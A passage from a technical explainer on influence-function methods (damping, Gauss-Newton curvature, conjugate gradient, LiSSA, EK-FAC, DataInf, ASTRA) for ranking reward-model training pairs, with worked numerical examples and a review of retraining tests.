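where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Stopping early is thus roughly equivalent to extra damping of 1/(αJ). With a largest eigenvalue of 100, α can be at most about 0.01, so 100 steps add damping of 1 to a nominal 0.01. Conjugate gradient doesn't obey this formula and makes faster progress, but it too tends to resolve large eigenvalues first. A curator who reports damping of 0.01 and stops after a few dozen steps may in effect be using much more.

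### Damping

Damping changes the answer even if the solver converges. It replaces an eigenvalue m by m + 0.01, and the inverse changes as follows.

| Eigenvalue | Exact weight | Weight with damping 0.01 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |

Damping of 0.01 hardly changes the weights of steep directions, but it gives all directions with curvature much smaller than 0.01 a weight of nearly 100. With very heavy damping, every direction gets about the same weight, and the score becomes a measure of gradient similarity.

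The error is largest for training examples whose gradients lie along flat directions. Few other examples have large gradients in these directions, so they should matter most for unusual examples, such as a preference pair about a rare topic or one containing a fact found nowhere else in the data. Klochkov and Liu similarly speculate that in language models the steepest directions represent sentence structure, keywords and general coherence, while flatter ones represent more specific content. To test this, they took ten sentences stating historical or scientific facts, plus a paraphrase of each, and compared their gradients in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Curvature-weighted alignment separated paraphrases from unrelated sentences more consistently than plain gradient similarity, under which unrelated sentences generally looked more alike. The test used only twenty sentences and doesn't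 identify what any single direction represents.

Damping can also reverse the ranking of training examples. If two directions have curvature 1 and 0.0001, and the validation gradient is (1, 0.1), a training example with gradient (−2, 0) has an exact score of 2, and one with gradient (0, −0.01) has an exact score of 10. With damping of 0.01, the scores become 1.98 and 0.099, so the second example's estimated harm falls from five times the first's to about a twentieth of it.

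The information lost in the flat directions helps to predict the effect of retraining, at least for the two small image classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested with damping of only 0.0001. They projected the solution onto the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001, and computed the LDS for each threshold. Leaving out the flat directions clearly reduced the LDS. The LDS also kept rising during the solve after the steep directions had converged.

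The best damping is not necessarily zero. Suppose one of 8,500 training pairs has a gradient component of 1 along the direction with curvature 0.0001. The exact formula predicts that deleting the pair moves the parameters by 10,000/8,500, or about 1.2 units, along that direction. A quadratic approximation of the loss may well be inaccurate over that distance. With damping, the predicted move is 0.012. Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training loss, where θ* is the trained parameter vector, so the damped score predicts the result of retraining with the parameters kept close to θ*. They call the difference from ordinary retraining a gap rather than an error, because the damped score predicts a different quantity. Reinforcement learning, however, will use a reward model retrained without that penalty.

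### Negative curvature

Damping of 0.01 changes an eigenvalue of −0.02 to −0.01. The inverse's weight in that eigenvector's direction then goes from −50 to −100, so damping doubles the magnitude it was meant to reduce. As the damping rises toward 0.02, the weight goes to minus infinity, and just above 0.02 it is large and positive. A small change in damping near 0.02 can therefore reverse the sign of any score that depends on that direction.

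The solver fails here because its step length, (r·r)/(d·Ad), minimises φ along d only if φ curves upwards in that direction. Suppose r and d are both the unit vector along the bad direction. Then d·Ad = −0.01 and the step length is −100. Along this line φ is an upside-down parabola, so the step takes the solver to the parabola's highest point, raising φ from 0 to 50.

A search direction usually mixes steep and downward-curving components, and their curvatures can nearly cancel, which makes the step very long. Suppose the damped matrix A has eigenvalues 1 and −0.01, and the validation gradient g has components 1 and 9.9 in those directions. Then d·Ad is only 0.0199, the first step length is about 4,975, and the residual after this step is about 500 times as long as the gradient. If the second component were 10.1, the step length would be about −5,125, and all scores after one step would change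 sign. Conjugate gradient can still reach A⁻¹g after p steps if the denominator d·Ad is never exactly zero, but that point is a saddle of φ and not a minimum, and p steps are too many for a large model.

Neural network Hessians often have negative eigenvalues, and Klochkov and Liu note that these aren't always small. Fisher and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in the Hessians of the two small language models they fine-tuned. They chose the smallest damping at which φ stayed bounded below along their solver's path. This corrects the step lengths, but it also evens out the weights of all positive eigenvalues smaller than the damping.

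### What the Gauss-Newton matrix drops

The alternative is to remove the source of the negative curvature. For a reward model, write u for the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, and ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) for the loss on one pair. Differentiating twice with respect to the parameters gives

∇²ℓ = σ(u)σ(−u) · ∇u∇uᵀ − σ(−u) · ∇²u.

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss and the second from the curvature of the network. Averaged over the training pairs, the first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Its weight σ(u)σ(−u) is positive and ∇u∇uᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either, and any positive damping makes it positive definite. Hong and colleagues call the second term the residual R, which is unrelated to the solver's residual. R can add negative or positive curvature, so dropping it may remove information as well as instability.

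Both cases occur in a LoRA adapter whose two matrices each hold one number, a and b, with a single training pair and u = ab. Training usually starts with one matrix at zero. At a = 1 and b = 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.64 and −0.39, and G has 0.25 and 0. Conjugate gradient would need damping above 0.39 on the Hessian, but 0.01 is enough on G. Later in training, at a = b = 2, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.123 and 0.018, and G has 0.141 and 0. G has zero curvature in the direction where the Hessian's eigenvalue is 0.018. With damping of 0.01, that direction's inverse weight is 100 under G and 36 under the Hessian, so here dropping R exaggerates how far the parameters can move.

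Hong and colleagues show that R is negligible if the model fits every training example almost perfectly, so that the slope of the loss with respect to the output is near zero, or if the network is wide enough to behave almost linearly during training. In networks with piecewise-linear activations, R vanishes within each layer but not between layers. A near-perfect fit is doubtful for preference data, because people disagree and many pairs keep a substantial loss. The slope is much larger for a pair with u = −2 than for one with u = 2, although both have the same weight in G. R therefore gives most weight to pairs that the reward model ranks against their label, which are the pairs that interest a curator looking for bad labels. Each pair contributes only 1/n of the matrix, however, so this matters mainly if there are many of them. Hong and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the substitution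 loses in small networks.

G also has a computational advantage for a reward model. Each pair has a single output u, so it contributes one direction, ∇u. With 8,500 pairs and 1.2 million adapter weights, G has at most 8,500 non-zero eigenvalues, and damping gives every other direction an eigenvalue of λ. Because these remaining eigenvalues are all equal, conjugate gradient finishes in at most 8,501 steps in exact arithmetic, instead of 1.2 million.

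The damped Gauss-Newton matrix is now the usual choice for language models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses it to define the practical influence score. *Steering by Influence* (2026) interprets the matrix's inverse as giving little weight to directions in which a small change would strongly alter the model's predictions on the reference data.

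### Drawing new data at every step

Every product so far has used the full training set. Suppose instead that the solver draws a new mini-batch at each step. The small system from earlier had the full matrix [[4, 1], [1, 3]], the vector (1, 2) and the exact answer (0.091, 0.636). Suppose one batch gives the matrix [[5, 1], [1, 2]] and another gives [[3, 1], [1, 4]]. Their average is the full matrix, so the mini-batch estimates are unbiased.

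With the first batch, the product is Ad = (7, 5), the step length is 5/17 ≈ 0.294, and the estimate is (0.294, 0.588). The residual is (−1.059, 0.529), which gives β = 0.280 and a new direction of (−0.779, 1.090). This direction is conjugate to the old one under the first batch's matrix, but under the full matrix dᵀAd′ is 2.96 instead of zero. The second batch then gives a step length of 0.288 and a final estimate of (0.070, 0.902).

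The solver's stored residual no longer measures how far off the estimate is. After the second step, the stored residual is (−0.70, −0.50), but the true residual, computed with the full matrix, is (−0.18, −0.78). The second step slightly increased the norm of the true residual, from 0.77 to 0.80.

Using the same two batches in the opposite order gives (0.193, 0.448). The two training examples from the earlier table, a and b, have exact scores of 0.31 and 0.64. The first order gives 0.32 and 0.90, and the second gives 0.48 and 0.45. This reverses their ranking, so the order in which the solver happened to draw the batches determines which example a curator deletes. The second run could also have stopped too soon under a 5% tolerance, because after one step its stored residual is 4% as long as g, while the true residual is 25% as long.

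Averaging many such runs doesn't recover the exact answer, because the step length has the sampled curvature in its denominator, and the average of 1/x is not 1 divided by the average of x. The mean of the two results is (0.131, 0.675). A solver with a fixed step size doesn't have this problem, since each of its updates is linear in the sampled matrix and the errors cancel on average. Klochkov and Liu prove this for such a solver and split its remaining error into a part that shrinks with the number of steps and a sampling error that shrinks only with larger batches. To converge at all, the solver needs a batch size of at least about twice the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For the language models they tested, that came to between 30 and 200 tokens, less than one typical training sequence.

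Keeping the same mini-batch for the whole run preserves conjugacy, but the solver then converges to the solution for that batch's matrix instead of the full-data matrix. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, measured how far the two matrices differ for an image classifier with batches of 512. They computed the 100 directions of highest curvature in one batch's Gauss-Newton matrix and compared the curvature along them with the full-data curvature. The batch curvature was about ten times too high. This is an example of regression to the mean. The curvature along these directions is extreme partly because of the particular images in the batch, so it is lower on other images. Different batches had similar eigenvalues but different directions.

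They also ran conjugate gradient on single batches and found that most of the steps went in the wrong direction when measured on other batches or the full data. This result probably only partly carries over to influence scores. Their vector g was the training gradient on the same batch, which is mostly noise for a trained model. An influence solve uses a validation gradient, which doesn't depend on the training batch. The overestimated curvature doesn't depend on g, so it should carry over.

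To fix this, they take the search directions from one batch and compute the step lengths on a second. They compared two batches of 512 with one batch of 1,024, using equal compute. The single-batch runs reached a slightly better peak and then diverged, while the two-batch runs stayed stable for all 30 steps without damping.

Reward-model adapters have many more weights than such batches have examples. By the argument above, a batch of 20 pairs, the size Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used, has Gauss-Newton curvature in at most 20 of 1.2 million directions. In all other directions, the damping is the only curvature available to the solver at that step.

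### What Fisher and colleagues prove

Fisher and colleagues ask a different question about accuracy. The training set is itself a sample, so even an exact influence calculation on it differs from the one that unlimited data would give. Let Iₙ(z) = −Hₙ⁻¹∇L(z) be the influence of example z on the parameters, computed from n examples, and let I(z) be its value for the whole population. Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

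‖Iₙ(z) − I(z)‖² ≤ C · R² · p*² · log³(p/δ) / (μ* · n),

where the length on the left is weighted by the population Hessian. R limits how fast the curvature can change as the parameters move, and μ* is the population Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. The effective dimension p* compares the spread of the gradients with the curvature, and it equals the number of parameters p when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model is correctly specified. Doubling the data halves the bound on the squared error.

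The theorem requires a convex loss with a unique minimum and a Hessian that doesn't change too abruptly. The gradients must not have heavy tails, and the Hessians of single examples must not differ too much from their average. Logistic regression meets these conditions when its inputs are bounded and its population Hessian is positive definite. The sample size must also be at least on the order of R²p*/μ*. If the effective dimension of a 1.2-million-weight adapter were close to its number of weights, 8,500 preference pairs would be far too few. The adapter's loss is also not convex.

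They then add the solver's error. To bring its squared error down to ε, conjugate gradient needs about √κ · log(Δ/ε) passes through the data, where κ is the condition number, as before, and Δ is the squared length of the exact answer. The total squared error is at most 8ε plus the statistical term above, so for a given sample size there is little point in reducing ε far below that term. With both errors counted, the bound for conjugate gradient is worse by a factor of √κ than that for a stochastic solver that corrects for its sampling noise. In the earlier example that factor is 100, ignoring constants.

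Another theorem, closer to data pruning, concerns the largest total effect that the influence formula predicts for deleting a given fraction of the data. It shows that this prediction also approaches its population value as n grows. But both the prediction and its population value come from the linear formula, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining would produce the predicted effect.

Their experiments fit the theory where its assumptions hold. In simulated linear and logistic regression with nine inputs, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/n. The theory doesn't apply to the fine-tuned question-answering model they tested, but the error still fell by a factor of ten as the training set grew from 40 to 300 examples. For a text-continuation model, more data made no clear difference, and the estimates varied widely. They suggest that no single example has much influence in such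 an open-ended task, so the estimates are mostly noise. Preference data may have the same problem if thousands of pairs each have a tiny effect.

### Which errors change the ranking

An error preserves the order of all possible training examples only if the computed vector is a positive multiple of the exact one. Few errors meet this condition. Leaving out the factor 1/n does, and so would overestimating the curvature by the same factor in every direction, if the damping grew by that factor too. The tenfold overestimate that Tatzel and colleagues measured can change the order, because it affects only the batch's steepest directions.

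Early stopping, damping, negative curvature, the Gauss-Newton substitution and mini-batches all change some directions more than others, so any of them can reorder examples. Damping is nearly harmless if the validation gradient lies along directions much steeper than λ, and dropping R is nearly harmless if the model fits its training pairs closely. Early stopping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two examples if their converged scores differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. Examples near the cut-off for deletion will often have scores closer together than that.

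A curator can watch whether the order settles during a run, and can also repeat the solve with new mini-batches. If that changes which pairs are in the worst tenth, the first ranking was unreliable. Damping and the Gauss-Newton substitution distort the ranking in the same way every time, so two runs with the same settings can produce the same wrong ranking. Changing the damping shows how much the ranking depends on it, but not which value comes closest to the effect of retraining.

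## Cheaper substitutes used on large models

Conjugate gradient needs a full pass over the training data at every step, which takes too much compute for large language models. Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size, a vector with one four-byte number per parameter takes up 208 gigabytes, and conjugate gradient stores four such vectors. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining, which they put at millions of dollars in 2023. A Hessian-vector product takes at least as much compute as a gradient, so a 50-step solve on all the data would cost at least as much as pretraining the model 50 times.

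Conjugate gradient can be too slow for much smaller models too. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) ran it on networks for tabular data with two hidden layers of 128 units. They left it out for an image classifier and a fine-tuned BERT language model because it took too long.

Unlike conjugate gradient, the LiSSA solver works with mini-batches. K-FAC, EK-FAC and DataInf instead replace the curvature matrix with one whose inverse has a simple formula. ASTRA combines the two approaches.

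### LiSSA: summing a series from small batches

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) uses the same idea as the geometric series. For a number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

With a = 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With a = 3, the terms are 1, −2, 4, −8, …, and the sum diverges. Multiplying a by a small number α makes the sum converge. With α = 0.25, αa is 0.75, the series sums to 1.333, and multiplying by α gives the correct answer, 1/3.

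The matrix version is the Neumann series. Write A for the damped curvature matrix and g for the validation gradient, as before. LiSSA starts from r₀ = g and repeats

rⱼ = g + (I − αA) rⱼ₋₁.

The vector αrⱼ then approaches A⁻¹g. Writing x for αr turns the update rule into x ← x − α(Ax − g), which is gradient descent on the quadratic φ with a fixed step size. LiSSA starts at αg, so its initial ranking is the same as that from gradient similarity, as it is for conjugate gradient.

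*Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016) introduced LiSSA as a method for training models. At each step, LiSSA draws one training example at random and uses its Hessian in place of the full Hessian. It averages the results of several runs to reduce the noise. Koh and Liang used the same recursion to compute influence scores.

The user has to choose the scale α, the batch size and the number of steps. Klochkov and Liu derive all three from properties of the Gauss-Newton matrix. They set α to 1/(m + λ), where m is the matrix's largest eigenvalue and λ is the damping. This is half the value at which the series stops converging in the steepest direction. They estimate m by projecting the matrix onto a small random subspace, which requires only matrix-vector products.

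The number of steps depends on the flattest directions, where the error shrinks most slowly because each step only multiplies it by 1 − αλ. Klochkov and Liu use 2/(αλ) steps, which leaves about 14% of the error in a completely flat direction. With damping λ = 5, they recommend a scale α of 0.0005, at least 50 tokens per batch and 1,000 steps for Llama-1 7B. For Mistral 7B, they recommend a scale of 0.0002, 200 tokens per batch and 2,000 steps.

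Too small a batch can make LiSSA diverge even if the scale is right for the full matrix. Suppose a model has one parameter, and one training example in a hundred has curvature 100 while the others have none. The average curvature is 1, so α = 0.5 is safe for the full matrix. But whenever a solver with a batch size of one draws the example with curvature 100, it multiplies its current estimate by 1 − 0.5 · 100 = −49. The average over infinitely many runs still converges, but any single run will almost certainly diverge. Averaging a few runs therefore doesn't fully make up for small batches. On an image classifier, Klochkov and Liu found that the average of ten runs with batches of 10 converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both used the same amount of data.

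LiSSA can need far fewer single-sequence products than conjugate gradient. For Llama-1 7B with damping of 5 and a dataset of 8,500 sequences, the 48 conjugate-gradient steps that guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error take 408,000 products. LiSSA needs about 1,500 steps for the same reduction and can converge with one sequence per step. This comparison leaves out LiSSA's sampling noise, which more steps don't remove. LiSSA's advantage also shrinks as the damping falls, because its number of steps grows with the condition number rather than with the square root, as in conjugate gradient. With damping of 0.01, LiSSA would need about 740,000 steps, or 87 passes over the data, compared with 1,060 passes for conjugate gradient.

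Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models with four A100 GPUs. To multiply a vector by the Gauss-Newton matrix, they ran the model at the current parameters and at two nearby points along the vector, then did one backward pass. They recommend LiSSA mainly as a baseline for checking methods that need less computation.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC: two small matrices per layer

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix with an approximation that is easy to invert. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 as a training method.

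Consider a layer that multiplies M inputs by a P × M weight matrix to produce P outputs. Let a be the vector of inputs for one training example, and let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is then saᵀ, so each of its entries is one input times one output gradient. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix contains the average product of every pair of those entries. K-FAC makes two assumptions about these averages:

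1. Weights in different layers don't interact, so only the blocks for single layers remain.
2. Within a layer, inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages.

Under the second assumption, the block depends only on C, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of ssᵀ. Up to centring, these are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the output gradients. The block is their Kronecker product C ⊗ S, a large matrix made of copies of S, each multiplied by one entry of C. Its inverse is C⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the validation gradient for the layer, written as a P × M matrix, the inverse block times that gradient is simply

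S⁻¹ V C⁻¹.

For example, a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 16.8 million weights, ignoring biases. Its full block has 281 trillion entries and would take up 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. C has 4.2 million entries and S has 67 million, so together they take up 285 megabytes.

K-FAC's independence assumption can make its curvature estimate too high or too low. For example, suppose a layer with one input and one output has inputs 1 and 2 on two training examples. If the output gradients are 2 and 1, the true curvature is the average of (1·2)² and (2·1)², which is 4, but K-FAC gives 2.5 · 2.5 = 6.25. If the output gradients are 1 and 2 instead, the true curvature is 8.5 and K-FAC still gives 6.25.

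EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, partly repairs this. It keeps the eigenvectors of C ⊗ S, which take little computation to get from those of C and S, but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. In the one-weight example, this gives the exact values of 4 and 8.5. In a larger layer an error remains, because the eigenvectors still come from the independence assumption. The measured curvatures add one number per weight, which brings the storage for the example layer to 352 megabytes. Damping only requires adding λ to each measured curvature.

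Grosse and colleagues had to adapt the method to language models, where each layer's gradient is a sum over many tokens. With 100 tokens, the curvature in a direction is 100 times the single-token value if the tokens' gradients are independent, but 10,000 times if they are identical. They computed C and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the curvatures with the summed gradients. They applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For their largest models, they also split each layer's matrices into smaller blocks to save memory.

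The gradients used to fit EK-FAC must be computed with labels sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the training labels, because the average outer product of these gradients then equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a reward model, this means picking the winner of each pair at random, using the probabilities the model assigns.

Fitting EK-FAC takes the most compute. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), the compute required grows with the cube of the layer width, so EK-FAC is most efficient when many validation targets or training examples share one fit. After fitting, each new target takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer. For a pretraining corpus, most of the remaining compute goes to the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues reduced it by searching only the 10,000 sequences with the most relevant word overlap,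 or by scoring dozens of targets in the same pass. One pass of gradients over 8,500 preference pairs takes little compute.

EK-FAC reduces storage by a smaller factor for LoRA adapters. It stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight, which is 5.25 for the example layer. A LoRA matrix with 2,048 inputs and 8 outputs has 16,384 weights, and EK-FAC stores 257 numbers for each, or 4.2 million in total. The full block has 268 million entries, so EK-FAC reduces storage by a factor of 64, compared with a factor of about 3 million for the example layer.

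More computation doesn't remove the error of either method. More data makes the estimates of C and S more precise, but the two assumptions remain. Wang and colleagues add that convolutional layers need further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image. K-FAC still does well in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues found it the most consistent of the three approximations they tested in pretraining.

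### DataInf: averaging inverses

DataInf needs neither repeated steps nor eigenvectors. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, treat each layer separately, as K-FAC does. Write vᵢ for the gradient of training example i in one layer. Their curvature matrix for the layer is the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ plus damping. Inverting this average is hard, so they average the inverses instead:

( (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ + λI )⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ( vᵢvᵢᵀ + λI )⁻¹.

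Each inverse on the right has an exact formula, known as the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(vvᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · ( I − vvᵀ / (λ + v·v) ).

Write g for the validation gradient in the layer. The influence score of training example k is then the sum over layers of

(1/λ) · [ (1/n) Σᵢ (g·vᵢ)(vᵢ·vₖ) / (λ + vᵢ·vᵢ) − g·vₖ ].

The last term, g·vₖ, is gradient similarity, and the sum before it contains all the curvature information. The formula uses only dot products between gradients. A program can go through the data once to add up the vectors vᵢ with their coefficients, then again to score each example. It needs to store only a few vectors, although many implementations save the gradients to avoid recomputing them. Min and colleagues, who used DataInf on their reward model, compressed each saved gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

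Averaging the inverses of matrices is not the same as inverting their average. Suppose every training gradient has length 1 and points in one of three perpendicular directions, and the damping is 0.01. The two resulting matrices then weight the directions as follows.

| Share of training examples in this direction | Weight under the true inverse | Weight under DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 41 |
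| 30% | 3.2 | 70 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 90 |

DataInf's weights are all too large, but by different factors, which can change the ranking. The true inverse gives the rarest direction 5.5 times the weight of the most common one, while DataInf gives it only 2.2 times the weight. Gradient similarity gives all three directions the same weight, so DataInf lies between gradient similarity and the true inverse.

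In a layer with many directions, DataInf can be much closer to gradient similarity. Without curvature, every direction would have weight 1/λ. Each training example reduces these weights by fractions that sum to (v·v)/(λ + v·v) over all perpendicular directions, which is less than 1. The average over examples is also less than 1, so at most one direction in each layer can lose more than half its weight. The true inverse removes more than half the weight of every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds the damping, and a layer can have thousands of those. This helps explain why Wei and colleagues found that DataInf and gradient similarity scores had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in most cases.

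Kwon and colleagues prove that, if the gradient entries and the damping are bounded, the difference between the two inverses grows at most with d², where d is the number of weights in the layer. A full 2,048 × 2,048 layer has 256 times as many weights as one of the LoRA matrices above, so its worst-case bound is about 65,000 times larger. They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA particularly well, but say the bound may be pessimistic. For a fixed damping it is very loose. All eigenvalues of both inverses lie between 0 and 1/λ, so the two can't differ by more than 1/λ in any direction, however large the layer is. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that DataInf is accurate on adapters.

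DataInf also starts from a different curvature matrix than EK-FAC, because it uses the actual training labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. For a preference pair whose chosen answer has a reward 2 lower than the rejected answer, the squared gradient has a weight of 0.78, compared with 0.10 in the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher, the weights are 0.014 and 0.10. These differences cancel on average if people choose answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, but mislabelled pairs break this condition. When the damping λ is small, averaging the inverses removes most of the discrepancy's effect, because vvᵀ/(λ + v·v) is nearly the same for a long gradient v as for a short one in the same direction.

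Kwon and colleagues list LiSSA's computation as growing with the square of the layer size and DataInf's as growing linearly. But they note in a footnote that a faster form of LiSSA, which they use in their experiments, scales the same way as DataInf. DataInf's speed advantage therefore comes from needing no iteration.

*HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) avoids DataInf's swap by shrinking the matrix to be inverted. It assumes that the columns of a LoRA matrix's gradient are independent, have mean zero and follow the same distribution. The curvature block then consists of identical copies of a smaller matrix B. In the rank-8 example, B has 4.2 million entries, while the full block has 268 million. The method inverts B by repeating X ← X(2I − BX), which squares the relative error at every step. An error of 0.6 falls to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and then 0.0003. More steps reduce the inversion error,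 but not any error from the assumption about columns.

### ASTRA: correcting EK-FAC with more steps

LiSSA is slow because it uses one step size for all directions. A step small enough for the steepest direction makes hardly any progress in the flattest. ASTRA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses EK-FAC to adjust the step in each direction. If P is the damped EK-FAC matrix, its update is

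x ← x − α P⁻¹ (Ãx − g),

where Ã is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from a new mini-batch.

If α = 1 and x starts at zero, the first step gives P⁻¹g, which is the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it using products with the actual Gauss-Newton matrix. The update stops changing x, on average, only when the full-data matrix times x equals g. This condition doesn't contain P, so EK-FAC's assumptions affect how quickly ASTRA converges but not the answer it converges to.

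The two-parameter system from earlier illustrates the correction. Its matrix is [[4, 1], [1, 3]], g is (1, 2), and the exact answer is (0.091, 0.636). Let P contain only the diagonal entries, 4 and 3, so it omits the interaction between the parameters, much as K-FAC omits interactions between layers. With α = 1 and the full matrix used at every step, the estimates are as follows.

| Step | Estimate | Score of a | Score of b |
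|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (approximation only) | (0.250, 0.667) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0.083, 0.583) | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 4 | (0.090, 0.632) | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Exact | (0.091, 0.636) | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The approximation alone gives example a about twice its true score, which makes it nearly equal to b's score. Three corrections bring both scores to within 1% of their exact values.

ASTRA needs only a few hundred iterations, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments it was also easier to tune than LiSSA. In the comparison where they tuned the step size, the best value for ASTRA was 0.01 on all four datasets, while the best value for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1, and LiSSA's results were very sensitive to the choice. ASTRA needs new iterations for each validation target, but all targets share the same EK-FAC fit. Its mini-batches leave some sampling noise, and its results still depend on the damping and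 the Gauss-Newton substitution.

### Comparing the costs

The table leaves out the final pass that computes the training gradients, which every method needs. A vector here has one entry per trained parameter, and a layer has M inputs and P outputs.

| Method | Curvature matrix | Does more computation remove the error? | Passes over the data | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Damped Hessian or Gauss-Newton matrix | Yes, apart from rounding | One per step, for each target | Four vectors |
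| LiSSA | Damped Hessian or Gauss-Newton matrix | Yes, but reducing the noise takes larger batches or more runs | From a fraction of one to dozens per target, depending on damping | A few vectors |
| EK-FAC | Gauss-Newton matrix, simplified within each layer | No | About two for fitting, on all or part of the data, then none per target | M² + P² + MP numbers per layer |
| DataInf | Average of vvᵀ, separately for each layer | No | One per target | A few vectors, or all training gradients if saved |
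| ASTRA | Damped Gauss-Newton matrix | Yes, but reducing the noise takes larger batches or more runs | EK-FAC's fit, plus a few hundred mini-batches per target | EK-FAC's storage plus a few vectors |

"Error" in the table means the distance from the score with the damped matrix, not from the effect of retraining. EK-FAC takes little compute for each target after the first. This is a large advantage for someone who wants separate scores for thousands of validation pairs, but it gains little for a curator with one validation set and a small adapter, who has only one target.

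### What the substitutes approximate

DataInf and EK-FAC approximate the same quantity that conjugate gradient computes, the damped inverse applied to the validation gradient. As Wei and colleagues explain, conjugate gradient and LiSSA solve the linear system iteratively, while EK-FAC and DataInf first simplify the Gauss-Newton matrix. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias are mistaken when they write that the methods of Kwon and colleagues (DataInf) and Grosse and colleagues (EK-FAC) "efficiently approximate the conjugate gradient method", because neither method reproduces its steps or search directions.

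A conjugate-gradient run that stops after 20 steps may be further from the converged score than EK-FAC is, especially in flat directions. Because EK-FAC is not an approximation of conjugate gradient, a difference between the two methods is not necessarily EK-FAC's error.

A curator can find out which of two vectors is closer to the converged solution with one full-data product for each. For each vector x, the curator computes Ax and then the ratio (g·x)²/(x·Ax). If g·x is positive for both, the vector with the larger ratio is closer in the curvature-weighted length, once each has been scaled to be as close as possible. The scaling doesn't affect the ranking. In the two-parameter system, the ratio is 1.25 for the first conjugate-gradient step, 1.31 for the diagonal approximation and 1.36 for the exact answer.

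## Tests of influence scores against retraining

To find out whether deleting the highest-scoring examples would improve the model, researchers delete data, retrain and compare the measured change with the predicted one. Checking that a solver has converged doesn't show whether the deletion would help.

### From logistic regression to a small network

Koh and Liang started with a model that meets the formula's assumptions, a regularised logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, ran conjugate gradient until it had solved the system, and selected the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores. Then they retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The measured changes in test loss closely matched the predictions. LiSSA was also accurate when they averaged ten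 runs of 5,000 steps, with one image per step. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

This loss has only one minimum, so retraining leads to the same model wherever it starts, whereas a neural network's loss has many minima, and the starting point can determine which one training reaches. This matters for Koh and Liang's better-known result, on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST. Training had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They computed scores using conjugate gradient with damping of 0.01 and tested the 100 most influential images. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.86.

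To measure those changes, they removed an image and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps, 6% of the original number. The result therefore shows that the scores predict how an existing network changes when training continues without an image, which is close to what the formula describes. It doesn't show that they predict how a network that had never seen the image would differ. The test also covers only the top-ranked images, whose effects are largest and easiest to measure.

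Koh and Liang found one clear failure of influence scores, with a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. This loss consists of two straight lines, so it has no curvature except at the kink. The influence scores were far too large. When they computed the scores with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with retraining under the original loss was 0.95. The Bradley–Terry loss in a reward model is already smooth, so it doesn't cause this problem.

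### The dispute over deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the good result for the small network carries over to larger ones. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. Like Koh and Liang, they retrained from the existing weights. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between scores and measured changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. The Hessian was singular without weight decay, so they had to add damping of 0.001. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened a network from 8 to 50 units, and it fell in deeper networks.

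The Iris results contain almost no solver error. Replacing the exact Hessian with LiSSA lowered the correlations only slightly, although the difference grew with depth. Most of the mismatch with retraining therefore came from something other than the solver.

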